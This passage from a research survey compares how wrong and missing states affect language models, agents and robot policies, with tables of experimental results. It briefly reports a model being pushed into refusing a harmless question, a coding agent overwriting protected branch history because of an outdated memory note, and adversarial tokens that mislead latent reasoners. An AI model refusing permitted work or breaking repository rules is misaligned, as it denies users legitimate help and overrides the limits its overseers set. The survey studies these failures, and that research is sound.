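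*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1.

With *p* = 2, this is Pythagoras's theorem, so only the total length of the change matters, not how it is divided. The original two directions are therefore no different from any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. For an even mixture, *x* and *y* are equal, and the equation gives the following values.

| *p* | Change along each direction | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|
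| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| No upper limit | 1.00 | 1.41 |

At *p* = 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a change along one direction to break the plateau. If either direction alone breaks it at 40°, the mixture breaks it at about 42°. In the last row, each direction has its own threshold, and a change along one doesn't bring the other closer to its threshold.

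The kind of error correction that superposition needs is only possible with *p* above 2. With *p* = 2, the model's response has at most as many independent directions of sensitivity as the activation has dimensions, so it cannot favour more features than that over everything else.

The main tests used Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings, but the newer method detected plateaus in this model.

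| Directions | How the experimenters obtained them | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Median *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active directions in the dictionary | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| Learned (MELBO) | A search for directions with the largest effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
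| Random differences | Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Any direction, with equal probability | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

The random differences are the most demanding control, because they follow the same pattern of variation as real activations and lack only a shared meaning. The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Their mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the experimenters changed the layer, the measure or the threshold, and across five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. When the experimenters gradually turned the contrastive directions into random ones, their median exponent fell from about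 2.4 to 2.

The measurements show that these models are more sensitive to the chosen directions than to mixtures of them. The claims that the directions are the model's own features and that error correction causes the difference are inferences. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two alternatives. Plateaus could be a general robustness acquired in training, or later layers could return activations to a curved surface where ordinary activations lie, without using fixed feature directions. In preliminary tests, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

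The measured advantage is small, but it may understate the real one, because the contrastive directions probably only roughly match the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. The exponent also doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to each direction. For some measures, that sensitivity differed by a factor of about 70 between the most and least effective directions, so the direction of a false signal can matter much more than a 5% difference suggests.

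### What gets through

A broken plateau shows only that a late activation has moved. Steering experiments, which push activations in a chosen direction to change a model's behaviour, show more about the content of the new output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim prompted Gemma with "The other day I met someone who". Without steering, the model described someone interested in moving to Austin. When they turned the activation 30° towards poverty, the false signal produced fluent text with a definite new meaning: the person "was so poor that he had no money to buy food".

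Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that altering one token's activation can make a model refuse a harmless question. They call the regions around ordinary activations basins, because later layers draw nearby activations together there. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lie in separate basins. The experimenters asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation of the answer's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and most of the later tokens' activations also fell in the refusal basin, although the experimenters had not altered them. They tested only one request and pushed the activation further than ordinary steering does, but the later layers clearly did not correct the change.

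The same team steered a Llama model from English towards Chinese, using 10,000 tokens of general web text. With the best fixed steering strength, the model's preferred next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time. This rose to 77.9% when they adjusted the strength so that each activation landed at the bottom of a neighbouring basin. The false signal worked slightly better when the resulting activation resembled a state the model ordinarily produces.

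Correction does not necessarily restore the right state, either. Finlayson and colleagues also inserted artificial activations with realistic statistics into three models. At many layers these activations shrank, while natural ones grew moderately. After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate, which the team interprets as movement towards more natural regions of activation space. But an artificial activation has no original to return to, so this process might turn a meaningless state into a plausible one that does not fit the sentence.

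Large random changes also move activations off their plateaus. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, saved activations while Llama 3.1 8B solved arithmetic problems step by step. They then inserted single activations into runs where the prompt asked for only the answer. From 100 problems, they kept about 65,000 replacements that led to the right answer, and rotated each inserted activation towards a random direction without changing its length. After a rotation of 41°, 82.5% still led to the right answer. The share fell to 67.0% at 60°, 33.3% at 76° and 20.7% at 90°, where the inserted activation was only noise. Some runs probably succeeded even then because the activations for the words of the question were intact. The average declines gradually, but it would do so even if each plateau ended abruptly, because it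 covers thousands of plateaus that end at different angles.

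## States that must fit their context and states a model ignores

A replacement value can mislead a network only if later layers can read and use it. The name mover's signal for "Tom" meets both conditions, but many replacements do not. A language model does worse with a KV cache it cannot read than when the information it needs is missing. But models trained to reason in vectors instead of words often give the same answers when those vectors come from another problem.

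### Replacing a KV cache

*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested whether one copy of a language model, the sender, can pass information from a passage to another copy, the reader, by sharing its KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and 200 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Each passage contained a short answer to a question. The sender received the whole passage. The reader received the passage with the answer blanked out, followed by the question. A reply counted as correct if the answer appeared within eight tokens.

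The reader's accuracy was 0.180 with its own cache of the blanked passage and 0.665 with its own cache of the full passage, and these two scores serve as reference points. The reader could answer some questions from the blanked passage because the remaining text sometimes reveals the answer. The lower score measures how well the model answers when information is missing but everything else in the cache fits together. It does not measure the effect of a cache full of zeros, which the study did not test.

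Deng and colleagues then altered the cache of the blanked passage by adding random noise or by blending in the cache of the full passage. They measured the size of each change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Change to the reader's cache | Cosine similarity to the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.180 |
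| Noise | 0.9999 | 0.180 |
| Noise | 0.999 | 0.120 |
| Noise | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Half-and-half blend with the full-passage cache | 0.9987 | 0.215 |
| Full-passage cache | 0.9949 | 0.445 |

At a similarity of 0.995, the noise is about a tenth as long as the original vector. The reader answered 1 of 200 questions with this noise, compared with 36 when the answer was missing, so the noise had made the rest of the passage unusable too. The genuine cache was slightly further from the original, yet it raised accuracy to 0.445. Accuracy probably fell short of 0.665 because the experimenters replaced only the positions that lined up in the two versions of the passage.

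An angle of about 6° was enough to cause this collapse, whereas predictions in GPT-2 small barely changed until experimenters rotated an activation by about 40°. The GPT-2 experiments altered the residual stream at a single token, while this noise affected the keys and values of the whole passage. The noise was also equally strong in every direction, as in the early tests of sparse autoencoders, and noise that followed the natural variation of the cache might have done less damage.

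### Genuine keys from other passages

To test more plausible replacements, Deng and colleagues this time started the reader with the cache of the full passage. They replaced each key in the cache with the most similar of 6,000 keys per layer that the reader had produced on other passages, first in one layer and then in more. The old and new keys had an average cosine similarity of 0.822, and the researchers set the noise in a parallel test to the same level.

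| Layers altered, counting from the first | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with genuine keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.745 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.615 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 28 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

With noise in one layer and the other 27 intact, the reader did far worse than with the answer missing, so an off-distribution state can be much worse than an absent one. Genuine keys did no harm in the first few layers, where the small gains may be due to chance, but they were useless once they filled every layer. Each key was in-distribution, since the reader had produced it on real text, but together the keys matched no passage the model could have read. Replacing every layer's keys this way gave an accuracy of at most 0.008 in all seven models tested, although the smallest could hardly do the task to begin with.

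The result for a single noisy layer may hold only near the start of the network, because the experimenters always began with the first layer. In a smaller test on the blanked passage, destroying either of the first two layers reduced accuracy from 0.180 to zero, while destroying layer 14 reduced it to 0.155 and destroying layer 27 raised it to 0.250. The scores also don't distinguish garbled text from confident mistakes.

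### How keys compete for attention

Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax in attention, which divides the weight among keys according to their relative scores. A tiny change can reverse the order of two keys with close scores, but even a large change has no effect if its direction is orthogonal to the query.

Suppose a query is (1, 3, 0) and three tokens, A, B and C, have the keys in the first row below. A token's score is the dot product of the query and the token's key, so A scores 1 × 20 + 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 23, B scores 20 and C scores 17. The example omits the scaling that real models apply to these scores to keep the numbers simple.

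| Case | Key of A | Key of B | Key of C | Attention to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (20, 1, 0) | (20, 0, 0) | (20, −1, 0) | 95%, 5%, 0.2% |
| A and B exchange keys | (20, 0, 0) | (20, 1, 0) | (20, −1, 0) | 5%, 95%, 0.2% |
| Third number raised to 10 | (20, 1, 10) | (20, 0, 10) | (20, −1, 10) | 95%, 5%, 0.2% |

In the second row, the two altered keys have a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals, yet the head now copies information from the wrong token. Both keys are ordinary, since each belonged to another token before the change. In the third row, the similarity is only about 0.89, but nothing changes because the query ignores the third number.

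If this explanation is right, damage to keys should matter more than damage to values, because the values are used only after the keys have determined the weights. The results matched this prediction. Accuracy was 0.180 without damage, 0.175 when noise replaced 5% of the numbers in the values, and 0.018 when it replaced 5% of the numbers in the keys. Deng and colleagues also tested whether later calculations magnify unnatural changes. Such changes had only about 1.5 times the effect of natural ones of the same size, which is too little to explain the collapse. This evidence is indirect because the experiments did not measure which tokens gained or lost attention.

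Short factual questions may be an especially hard test, because the answer depends on attention to a few words. The conclusion also applies only to caches made without reference to the reader's own. Deng and colleagues cite other work in which researchers fitted a conversion between related models to the reader's caches and kept most of the original quality.

A cache that the model can read may still do harm if it covers the wrong passage. In another test, the reader kept its own cache of the blanked passage and could also attend to the sender's cache. Its accuracy was 0.555 without any training. Adding caches from copies of the model that had read unrelated passages lowered accuracy to 0.375 with one such cache, 0.155 with three and 0.070 with seven. The last two scores are below the 0.180 for missing information, even though the answer was still available. This supports the claim that plausible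 but irrelevant information can be worse than none, but the reader also had much more text to search.

### Activations that must fit across layers

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared missing and borrowed states in the residual stream of two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in two forms, one asking for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones. They added an untrained token to the end of each prompt and overwrote its activation in a block of middle layers (layers 11 to 20 in the smaller model). They then compared the new reply with the unaltered one, using a score that combines similarity in meaning and length and equals 1 for identical replies.

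| Replacement | Median similarity to the unaltered reply |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.662 |
| Random activations of the same token | 0.624 |
| Activations from the other form of the same question | 0.877 |

Gao and colleagues drew the random activations from real ones, but separately for each layer, so neighbouring layers could receive states from different prompts. These activations changed the replies more than zeros did, but the difference was small given how widely the scores varied. The matched activations, which came from a single run on the same question, changed the replies least and raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. The match in content probably helped as much as the match between layers, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

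The token's position mattered too. When the experimenters moved it in front of the answer options or the question and made the same matched swap, more than 95% of the replies were incoherent or lacked a usable answer. They compared these results with swaps at the end of the prompt, not with tokens that were moved but not swapped, so the unusual position may have caused some of the failures.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

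A language model usually reasons by writing out steps and reading each word back as input. In latent reasoning, it skips the words and feeds an internal vector back in instead. COCONUT, a method from 2024, starts with written steps and replaces them one by one with vectors during training. CODI trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with six vectors, and to match its internal state just before the answer across the two cases. The vectors are activations that are supposed to hold intermediate results, so replacing them should directly test whether they do.

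In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained GPT-2 small with COCONUT on school maths problems. In one version, the model chose between the right answer and a wrong one, and in the other it produced the number itself. After training on the two-choice version, replacing all the vectors with zeros preserved 91.9% of the correct answers, compared with 93.3% for mean vectors and 92.2% for noise of the same length as the originals. Zeros also corrected 18.0% of the wrong answers, so the model's own vectors sometimes interfered.

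In the open-ended version, the model depended more on its vectors as training went on. The next table gives the share of answers that changed when the experimenters replaced all the vectors with either noise or vectors from another question.

| Version | Noise, early in training | Noise, end of training | Swap, early in training | Swap, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice | 31.6% | 10.1% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
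| Open-ended | 64.1% | 87.4% | 88.7% | 93.2% |

Swaps changed more answers than noise in all four comparisons, but by less than two points in the two-choice version. A changed answer is not necessarily a new mistake, since the open-ended model got only 35.6% of its validation problems right. The results of the two versions may differ because a model can often pick the likelier of two options without working through the problem, but cannot produce an exact number that way. Jin and colleagues caution that they trained the two models separately and that the tasks differ in other respects.

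They also used logic puzzles in which changing one premise reverses the correct answer. During the middle of COCONUT training, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Over the same period, the share of correctly solved puzzles on which the model changed its answer to match the new premise fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. As in the true-or-false experiments, the researchers swapped in vectors from a puzzle with the opposite answer, but here the swaps between original and changed puzzles altered only 2 of 2,430 answers.

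In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared vectors with written reasoning in four larger models. They swapped one or the other between questions from MMLU, which has four options per question.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with vectors, before and after the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
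| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Written reasoning from another question lowered two of the models' accuracy to about 25%, the same as guessing. This would happen if they adopted the other question's answer, which is correct for the current question about a quarter of the time. Vectors from another question lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

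The swaps may be harmless because they introduce little false information, rather than because these models can cope with it. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports that COCONUT's vectors for different problems become almost identical after two reasoning steps. A swap after that replaces a vector with a near copy of itself.

### When zeros do more harm than a swap

A model can ignore what a vector contains and still need a vector of the usual kind. Jin and colleagues used the CODI method to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the logic puzzles. Replacing the model's vectors with zeros changed 36.91% of its answers, but replacing them with means changed only 0.39%, and replacing them with noise of the usual length changed 1.40%. The noise had a random direction, so the zeros probably disturbed the model because their length was unusual.

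The same pattern appears in models that learn from pictures of written reasoning or from parts of a photograph. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoT and DLR-SFT, which both compress images of written reasoning into a short series of states. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested Monet and three other models that answer questions about photographs. The table gives accuracy after each replacement.

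| Model | Own vectors | Vectors from another input | Noise | Zeros | No vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43% | 42% | 1% | not tested | 1% |
| DLR-SFT | 53% | about 53% | 52% | not tested | 51% |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 76% | 75% | 71% | 41% | 78% |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 83% | 81% | 82% | 85% | 83% |

RoT's results are the opposite of what the claim predicts. Plausible vectors from the wrong problem did almost no harm, while deleting the vectors made nearly every answer wrong. A constant vector worked as well as the original, so Wei and colleagues describe RoT's vectors as interchangeable control signals that carry no reasoning about the specific problem. No replacement had much effect on DLR-SFT. Its accuracy fell to 1% only when the experimenters removed the question from the answering step.

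Before reinforcement learning, Monet lost 35 points when the experimenters replaced its vectors with zeros, but none when they left the vectors out. Zeroing vectors can therefore have a very different effect from omitting them, even at the same place in the same model. The model still processes a zero vector as an input, and that input is unlike anything the model normally produces.

### Models that do depend on their vectors

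*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some models depend heavily on their vectors. The researchers searched for a few meaningless tokens that would lead a model to a wrong answer when placed before a maths problem. They then swapped the reasoning between the plain problem and the version with these tokens. For comparison, they used Qwen3-0.6B, which reasons in words.

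| Model | Plain problem, own reasoning | Plain problem, misled reasoning | Misleading version, own reasoning | Misleading version, reasoning from the plain problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (words) | 70.67% | 35.33% | 32.33% | 70.33% |
| CODI | 56.00% | 33.00% | 2.67% | 25.67% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67% | 10.67% | 0.67% | 23.67% |
| PCCoT | 48.33% | 25.00% | 0.33% | 30.33% |
| CoLaR | 27.33% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 25.33% |
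| RoT | 24.33% | 23.67% | 0.67% | 1.00% |

CoLaR's answers depended almost entirely on its vectors. Misled vectors made its answers to plain problems wrong, and sound vectors corrected its answers to misleading ones. RoT's answers depended on the question, consistent with Wei and colleagues' findings. CODI fell between the two, but it had hardly responded to means or noise on the logic puzzles, so a model's dependence on its vectors may vary with the task. The experimenters did not delete the vectors in these text models, so their results show how far a plausible wrong state can mislead each model, but not whether a missing one would have been less harmful.

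Viveiros and colleagues compared the effects of correct, wrong and missing vectors in visual models trained on tasks that required using them. They hid the part of each photograph needed to answer the question and supplied it only through vectors computed from the missing piece. The model scored 75% with the right vectors and 61% with vectors from an unrelated image. Noise and zeros both gave 59%, the same as a model trained without the vectors. In a second task, about rotating shapes like Tetris pieces, the scores were 86% with the right vectors, 30% with vectors from another problem, 26% with noise and 25% with zeros, which is the score expected from guessing.

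Wrong vectors were thus no worse than missing ones in either task, even though the models used the wrong vectors. But accuracy could hardly have shown a difference in the shapes task, because a model is right a quarter of the time whether it spreads its probability evenly over four options or confidently picks an arbitrary one.

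## Wrong versus missing information in text, memory and camera images

Systems in everyday use also encounter wrong or missing information without anyone editing their activations. A calculation may contain a wrong number, a stored note may be out of date, and a camera may freeze or go dark. Experiments on such cases also compare wrong with missing information, but they are only analogous to ablation experiments. Nearly all of them change a system's input or stored information and then let every layer process it normally, so they cannot establish what happens inside a network when one activation is wrong or missing, though they do measure practical consequences such as wrong answers, unsafe commands and collisions.

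### Wrong and deleted steps in a calculation

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, on written solutions to maths problems. Each solution had one intermediate number changed or deleted. The table shows how often the model still reached the right answer.

| Position of the number | Right answers after deletion | Right answers after corruption |
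|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

Deleting a number near the end did little harm, probably because the remaining steps already contained most of the calculation. At every position, the model gave fewer than half as many right answers when a number was wrong as when it was deleted. The model could have checked the wrong number against the problem, but it pointed out an error only 34% of the time.

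In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to school maths problems, with either a wrong equation or some steps left out. Larger models recovered much better. The table shows the accuracy six of the models lost, in percentage points, compared with intact beginnings.

| Model | Loss from a wrong equation | Loss from skipped steps |
|---|---|---|
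| Ministral 3B | 58 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 18 | 2 |

Each test used only 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The tests also differed in form, because the one with skipped steps asked for the final answer immediately. The trend is clear despite these limits. Both models had the full problem, but GPT-4o mini did not check a wrong sum and built on it without comment, while Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error a typo and recalculated the value.

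### Unsupported facts that a model can use

Madiraju also added unsupported facts to maths problems. Some could be used to answer the question that followed. When the added text was "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3" and the question asked for the total in dollars, a model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. Other facts were no help in answering the question. When the added text was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", followed by the same question, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information.

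The table shows results for facts about a person named in the problem, with 150 questions per condition. A reply could both flag the question as unanswerable and answer it.

| Model | Flagged, unusable fact | Flagged, usable fact | Answered, unusable fact | Answered, usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
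| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Madiraju also tested facts about people who did not appear in the problems. Across both sets of questions, the models flagged usable facts 8 to 30 percentage points less often than unusable ones, and answered 9 to 37 points more often. The exact rates are uncertain because a program sorted the replies by looking for set phrases, and Madiraju checked only 40 replies by hand.

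However, accepting a usable fact is not necessarily a mistake. A person who begins a question with "given that" normally expects the listener to accept what follows, and $42 is the right answer if the price is $3. The models had no instruction to reject facts that were missing from the problem. Madiraju accepts this objection and concludes only that models check more when they have nothing to calculate with. Accepting an unsupported fact is riskier when it comes from a web page or another program, since neither has a user's right to decide what the question assumes.

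An instruction to abstain does not reliably stop models from answering when the text they are given contains false information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from five passages, and to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a false answer in place of the right one, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or number.

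This is weaker support than it appears for the claim that missing information makes models cautious and wrong information does not. The altered passage contained enough information to answer, so the models were following the instruction. They also had little knowledge to check the passage against, since they could answer only 12.0% of these questions correctly without any passages. When Setiawan added a check against the model's own knowledge, the share of misleading questions answered fell to 13.3%, but the models also abstained on about half of the questions they had answered correctly from sound passages.

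The order reverses when a model judges someone else's reasoning. Madiraju asked four models whether the answer followed in worked solutions that were intact, had an invented fact added, or had a necessary step deleted. The largest model, Gemma-4-26B, rejected 29.3% of the solutions with invented facts, 4.7% of those with deleted steps and 2.0% of the intact ones. The smaller models treated the two kinds of error almost alike, though one approved nearly everything. Approving a solution with a deleted step can be reasonable if the reader can infer the step.

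Other work finds that models have trouble noticing omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models scored 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deleted text than inserted text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, explains that attention has nothing to attend to at a gap, and reports that marking the gaps with placeholders restores much of the lost performance. So a model can handle missing information well while solving a problem and still fail to notice that the information is missing.

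### Outdated and deleted records in an agent's memory

An agent is a language model that takes actions with software tools, often over many tasks. It may store notes about its environment and reuse them after they are no longer true. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that a branch of a code repository is unprotected. An agent that relies on this note may overwrite the branch's history even though the rules now forbid it. With a corrected note, it submits its changes for review instead.

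Peng and colleagues tested a GPT-5.6 agent on 150 coding cases. In 125 of them the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 it had to stop. They changed or removed one relevant record and kept everything else the same. They used three main measures:

- Overall correctness is the share of all cases that end with the right result and no broken safety rule.
- Act completion is the same share among the 125 cases that require an operation.
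- The unsafe action rate is the share of all cases in which the agent breaks at least one safety rule.

A case cannot be both correct and unsafe, so the remaining cases are failures in which the agent broke no rule. The last column of the table gives their share.

| Record | Overall correctness | Act completion | Unsafe action rate | Failed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
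| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% | 18.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% | 45.3% |

Removing the record instead of corrupting it reduced unsafe cases from 64 to 14, but raised correct ones only from 58 to 68. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from replacing unsafe failures with harmless ones. The agent no longer had a false record to act on, but it also lacked information it needed for the task.

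Peng and colleagues built a system that repairs corrupted records to restore both safety and usefulness. It removes or changes one record at a time and checks whether the agent's planned action changes, much as ablation tests whether a component affects an output. It then checks the influential records against the current repository, or asks the developer, and saves the correction. Starting from corrupted records, the agent reached 93.3% overall correctness with no unsafe actions.

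Removing a record does less harm when the same information is available elsewhere. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had language models cross a grid of ice with holes in it. The models received a note about each of the 64 squares, but about 14% of the notes were out of date. They could also see the current grid at every step. The table shows how often the models reached the goal or fell into a hole.

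| Model | Goal, outdated notes | Fell, outdated notes | Goal, no notes | Fell, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.8% | 21.6% | 83.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 80.0% | 12.0% | 80.0% | 8.0% |

Every model fell less often without notes than with outdated ones, and reached the goal at least as often. With outdated notes, GPT-4o fell after an average of 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 steps for a successful crossing, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into the holes. When the ice changed during the crossing, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with the notes than without them, so outdated notes are not always worse than none.

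*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from removal. The experimenters corrected a false fact in memory but left in place a conclusion that depended on the old version. Accuracy on 462 questions was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion and 99.6% without it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the errors came from the false content rather than the extra text. Removal helped here because the corrected fact was still in memory.

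Deleting a valid record can be dangerous, however, because an agent can mistake a missing warning for permission. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes agents that could look up two current records before making a decision. They followed an outdated constraint in 116 of 150 cases, usually because they had looked up other records. When the experimenters deleted a valid constraint from memory, the agents made the wrong decision in 32 of 150 cases.

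### Black and frozen camera images

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how two camera faults affect π0.5 and GR00T, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot arm had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. In a blackout, one camera sent only black images. In a freeze, one camera kept sending the image from the moment the fault began.

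A frozen image is in-distribution because the camera took it, but as the arm moves, the image becomes inconsistent with the other camera and the arm's position readings. A black image contains no information about the scene and is off-distribution for a model that never saw one in training. The faults in the next table were present from the start of each attempt, and each condition had 450 attempts.

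| Fault | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Black scene image | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Frozen scene image | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Black wrist image | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Frozen wrist image | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The physical effects differed even more. In 150 attempts per condition on one group of tasks, Suh and colleagues recorded how often contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second and how often a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. Neither happened in any attempt with working cameras.

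| Model and faulty camera | High force, black | High force, frozen | Joint too fast, black | Joint too fast, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, scene | 1.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| π0.5, wrist | 0.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GR00T, scene | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T, wrist | 3.3% | 28.0% | 3.3% | 82.0% |

π0.5 touched objects other than its target in 1.4% of time steps when its wrist image was black and in 19.5% when the image was frozen. It pushed one of these objects more than 2 cm out of place in 5.3% of attempts with the black image and in 42.7% with the frozen one. The frozen image must have led the arm in worse directions. Robots often moved less during a blackout, which could explain part of the difference, but π0.5's movement commands were about equally large under both faults (0.67 and 0.65, compared with 0.76 normally).

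The harm from a freeze takes time to develop. During the first second, the commands under a frozen wrist image pointed in almost the same direction as normal ones, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the similarity was only −0.10 to 0.07, which shows no clear relation to normal commands. By then, the arm had moved away from the position shown in the frozen image. Under a black wrist image, the similarity was still about 0.75.

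Tests on a real robot partly matched the simulation results. The robot, controlled by π0.5, had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded nine times with a black scene image, five times with a frozen one, and never with either fault in the wrist camera. In two of the nine successes, it also touched something it should not have. The simulated arm had come closer to its joint limits under a freeze, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

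### Why a black image can cause more drops

When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the order reversed for dropped objects, with more drops under a black image than a frozen one. π0.5 dropped its target in 4.0% of attempts with a black image and 2.0% with a frozen one, and GR00T in 6.7% and 4.0%. These differences could be due to chance, but they were much larger in versions of the models trained without readings of the arm's position. Those versions dropped the object in 28.7% and 42.7% of attempts with a black image, and both did so in 6.7% with a frozen one.

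A likely reason is that an image taken just after the gripper closed still correctly shows the gripper holding the object, although its view of the arm's surroundings is out of date. A black image removes the evidence that the robot is holding anything, and Suh and colleagues found that blackouts made the models switch between opening and closing the gripper. The position readings include the gripper's fingers, so they can replace some of the missing evidence.

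When the scene camera failed instead, the models with position readings dropped more objects under a freeze (5.3% and 4.7%) than under a blackout (2.0% and 2.7%), so neither fault is always safer. The safer fault depends on which facts the old image still shows correctly and which of those the next movement relies on.

### Training on blackouts

Suh and colleagues applied the idea behind dropout to cameras by training π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the examples. The table shows task success on the same group of tasks when that camera failed.

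| Fault | Ordinary training | Training with blackouts of that camera |
|---|---|---|
| Black scene image | 22.0% | 94.0% |
| Frozen scene image | 2.7% | 53.0% |
| Black wrist image | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Frozen wrist image | 0.0% | 30.0% |

Training on missing images thus gave some protection against outdated ones, perhaps because the model learned to rely less on that camera. During a blackout, the trained models paid more attention to the other camera. Forcing an ordinary model to divide its attention in the same way raised its success rate with a black scene image to only 26.7%, so training must have changed more than the division of attention.

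Training GR00T on wrist blackouts raised its success rate with a black wrist image from 8.0% to 93.3%, but it still never succeeded when the wrist image was frozen. The same training lowered its success rate with a black scene image from 44.7% to 34.7%.

The physical results were mixed too. When the scene image was frozen, π0.5 displaced another object in 25.3% of attempts, and training on scene blackouts reduced this to 6.0%. When the wrist image was frozen, the version without position readings had excessive joint speeds in 2.93% of time steps, and training on wrist blackouts reduced this to 0.39%. But contact with objects other than the target rose from 5.91% to 9.98% of time steps, and the robot still failed at every task.

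### Replacing a faulty image's activations

One of Suh and colleagues' experiments did change activations. When a program detected a black or repeated image, it used mean ablation as a repair, replacing the vectors the model had computed from that image with their averages over normal images. Each comparison below covers 150 attempts by π0.5.

| Fault | Success without replacement | Success with replacement |
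|---|---|---|
| Black scene image from the start | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| Frozen scene image from the start | 6.0% | 68.0% |
| Black wrist image from the start | 23.3% | 24.0% |
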